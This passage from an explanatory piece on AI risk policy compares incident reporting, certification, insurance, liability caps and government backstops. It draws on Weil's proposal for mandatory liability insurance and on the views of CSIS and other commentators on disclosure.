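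Reducing ambiguity can still do harm when it removes a deterrent to adoption and nothing replaces it. Suppose the trading agent does $1 million of harm to others each year, and accurate tests show that it will earn the bank between $0.1 million and $0.3 million. The bank adopts it, and everyone together is about $0.8 million a year worse off. If the bank also had to pay for the harm to others, it would not adopt the agent, even with the ambiguity gone.

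### Producing information and shifting losses

Incident reports and tests provide information about how often AI fails, while a liability cap or a government backstop only changes who pays when it does. Insurance always shifts losses, and it also provides information if the insurer inspects its customers and shares what it learns from claims.

| Policy | Can it suggest false precision? | Can it reduce care? | Can it encourage use that harms outsiders? |
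|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes, if people mistake counts for rates | No, because the firm still pays | Less so if reports include outsiders' losses |
| Certificate based on tests | Yes, and every user shares the error | Only if it brings legal protection | Yes, if the tests cover only buyers' losses |
| Insurance with inspections | Yes, if the premium is mostly a guess | Only a little, if the insurer rewards care | Yes, for harm that outsiders cannot claim for |
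| Insurance at a flat price | Yes, if buyers read the price as a sign of safety | Yes | Yes, for harm that outsiders cannot claim for |
| Liability cap | No, because it requires no estimate of the odds | Yes | Yes, because victims bear the rest |
| Government backstop | No, for the same reason | Yes, unless the industry pays first | Yes, if taxpayers bear losses that firms could prevent |

A safe harbour combines a certificate with a cap on liability, so it can have the faults of both. Weil objects that it encourages developers to do whatever earns the legal protection, whereas full liability would encourage any precaution worth its cost. If the certifier has misjudged the risk, developers will neglect the precautions that matter, and victims will be unable to claim compensation.

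Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and give them no protection from lawsuits. Insurers would charge more for a system they could not evaluate, so a developer could lower its premium by letting them test it. A new training run or a release of the model's weights would trigger a new assessment. The developer would then pay for the ambiguity it creates, a cost that a cap leaves with the victims. For catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover, he suggests that courts award punitive damages after near misses, so that developers pay something for these risks before a catastrophe happens.

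The order of these policies also matters. A government that offers a backstop before it collects incident data cannot know how much it has promised to pay, and it gives companies less reason to find out. CSIS would therefore build the incident database first and only prepare the backstop. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will make AI safer, while Trout thinks they can, but all three want the law to require more disclosure. In cybersecurity, California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to report breaches of personal data, but Congress did not pass a broader reporting law for attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022.
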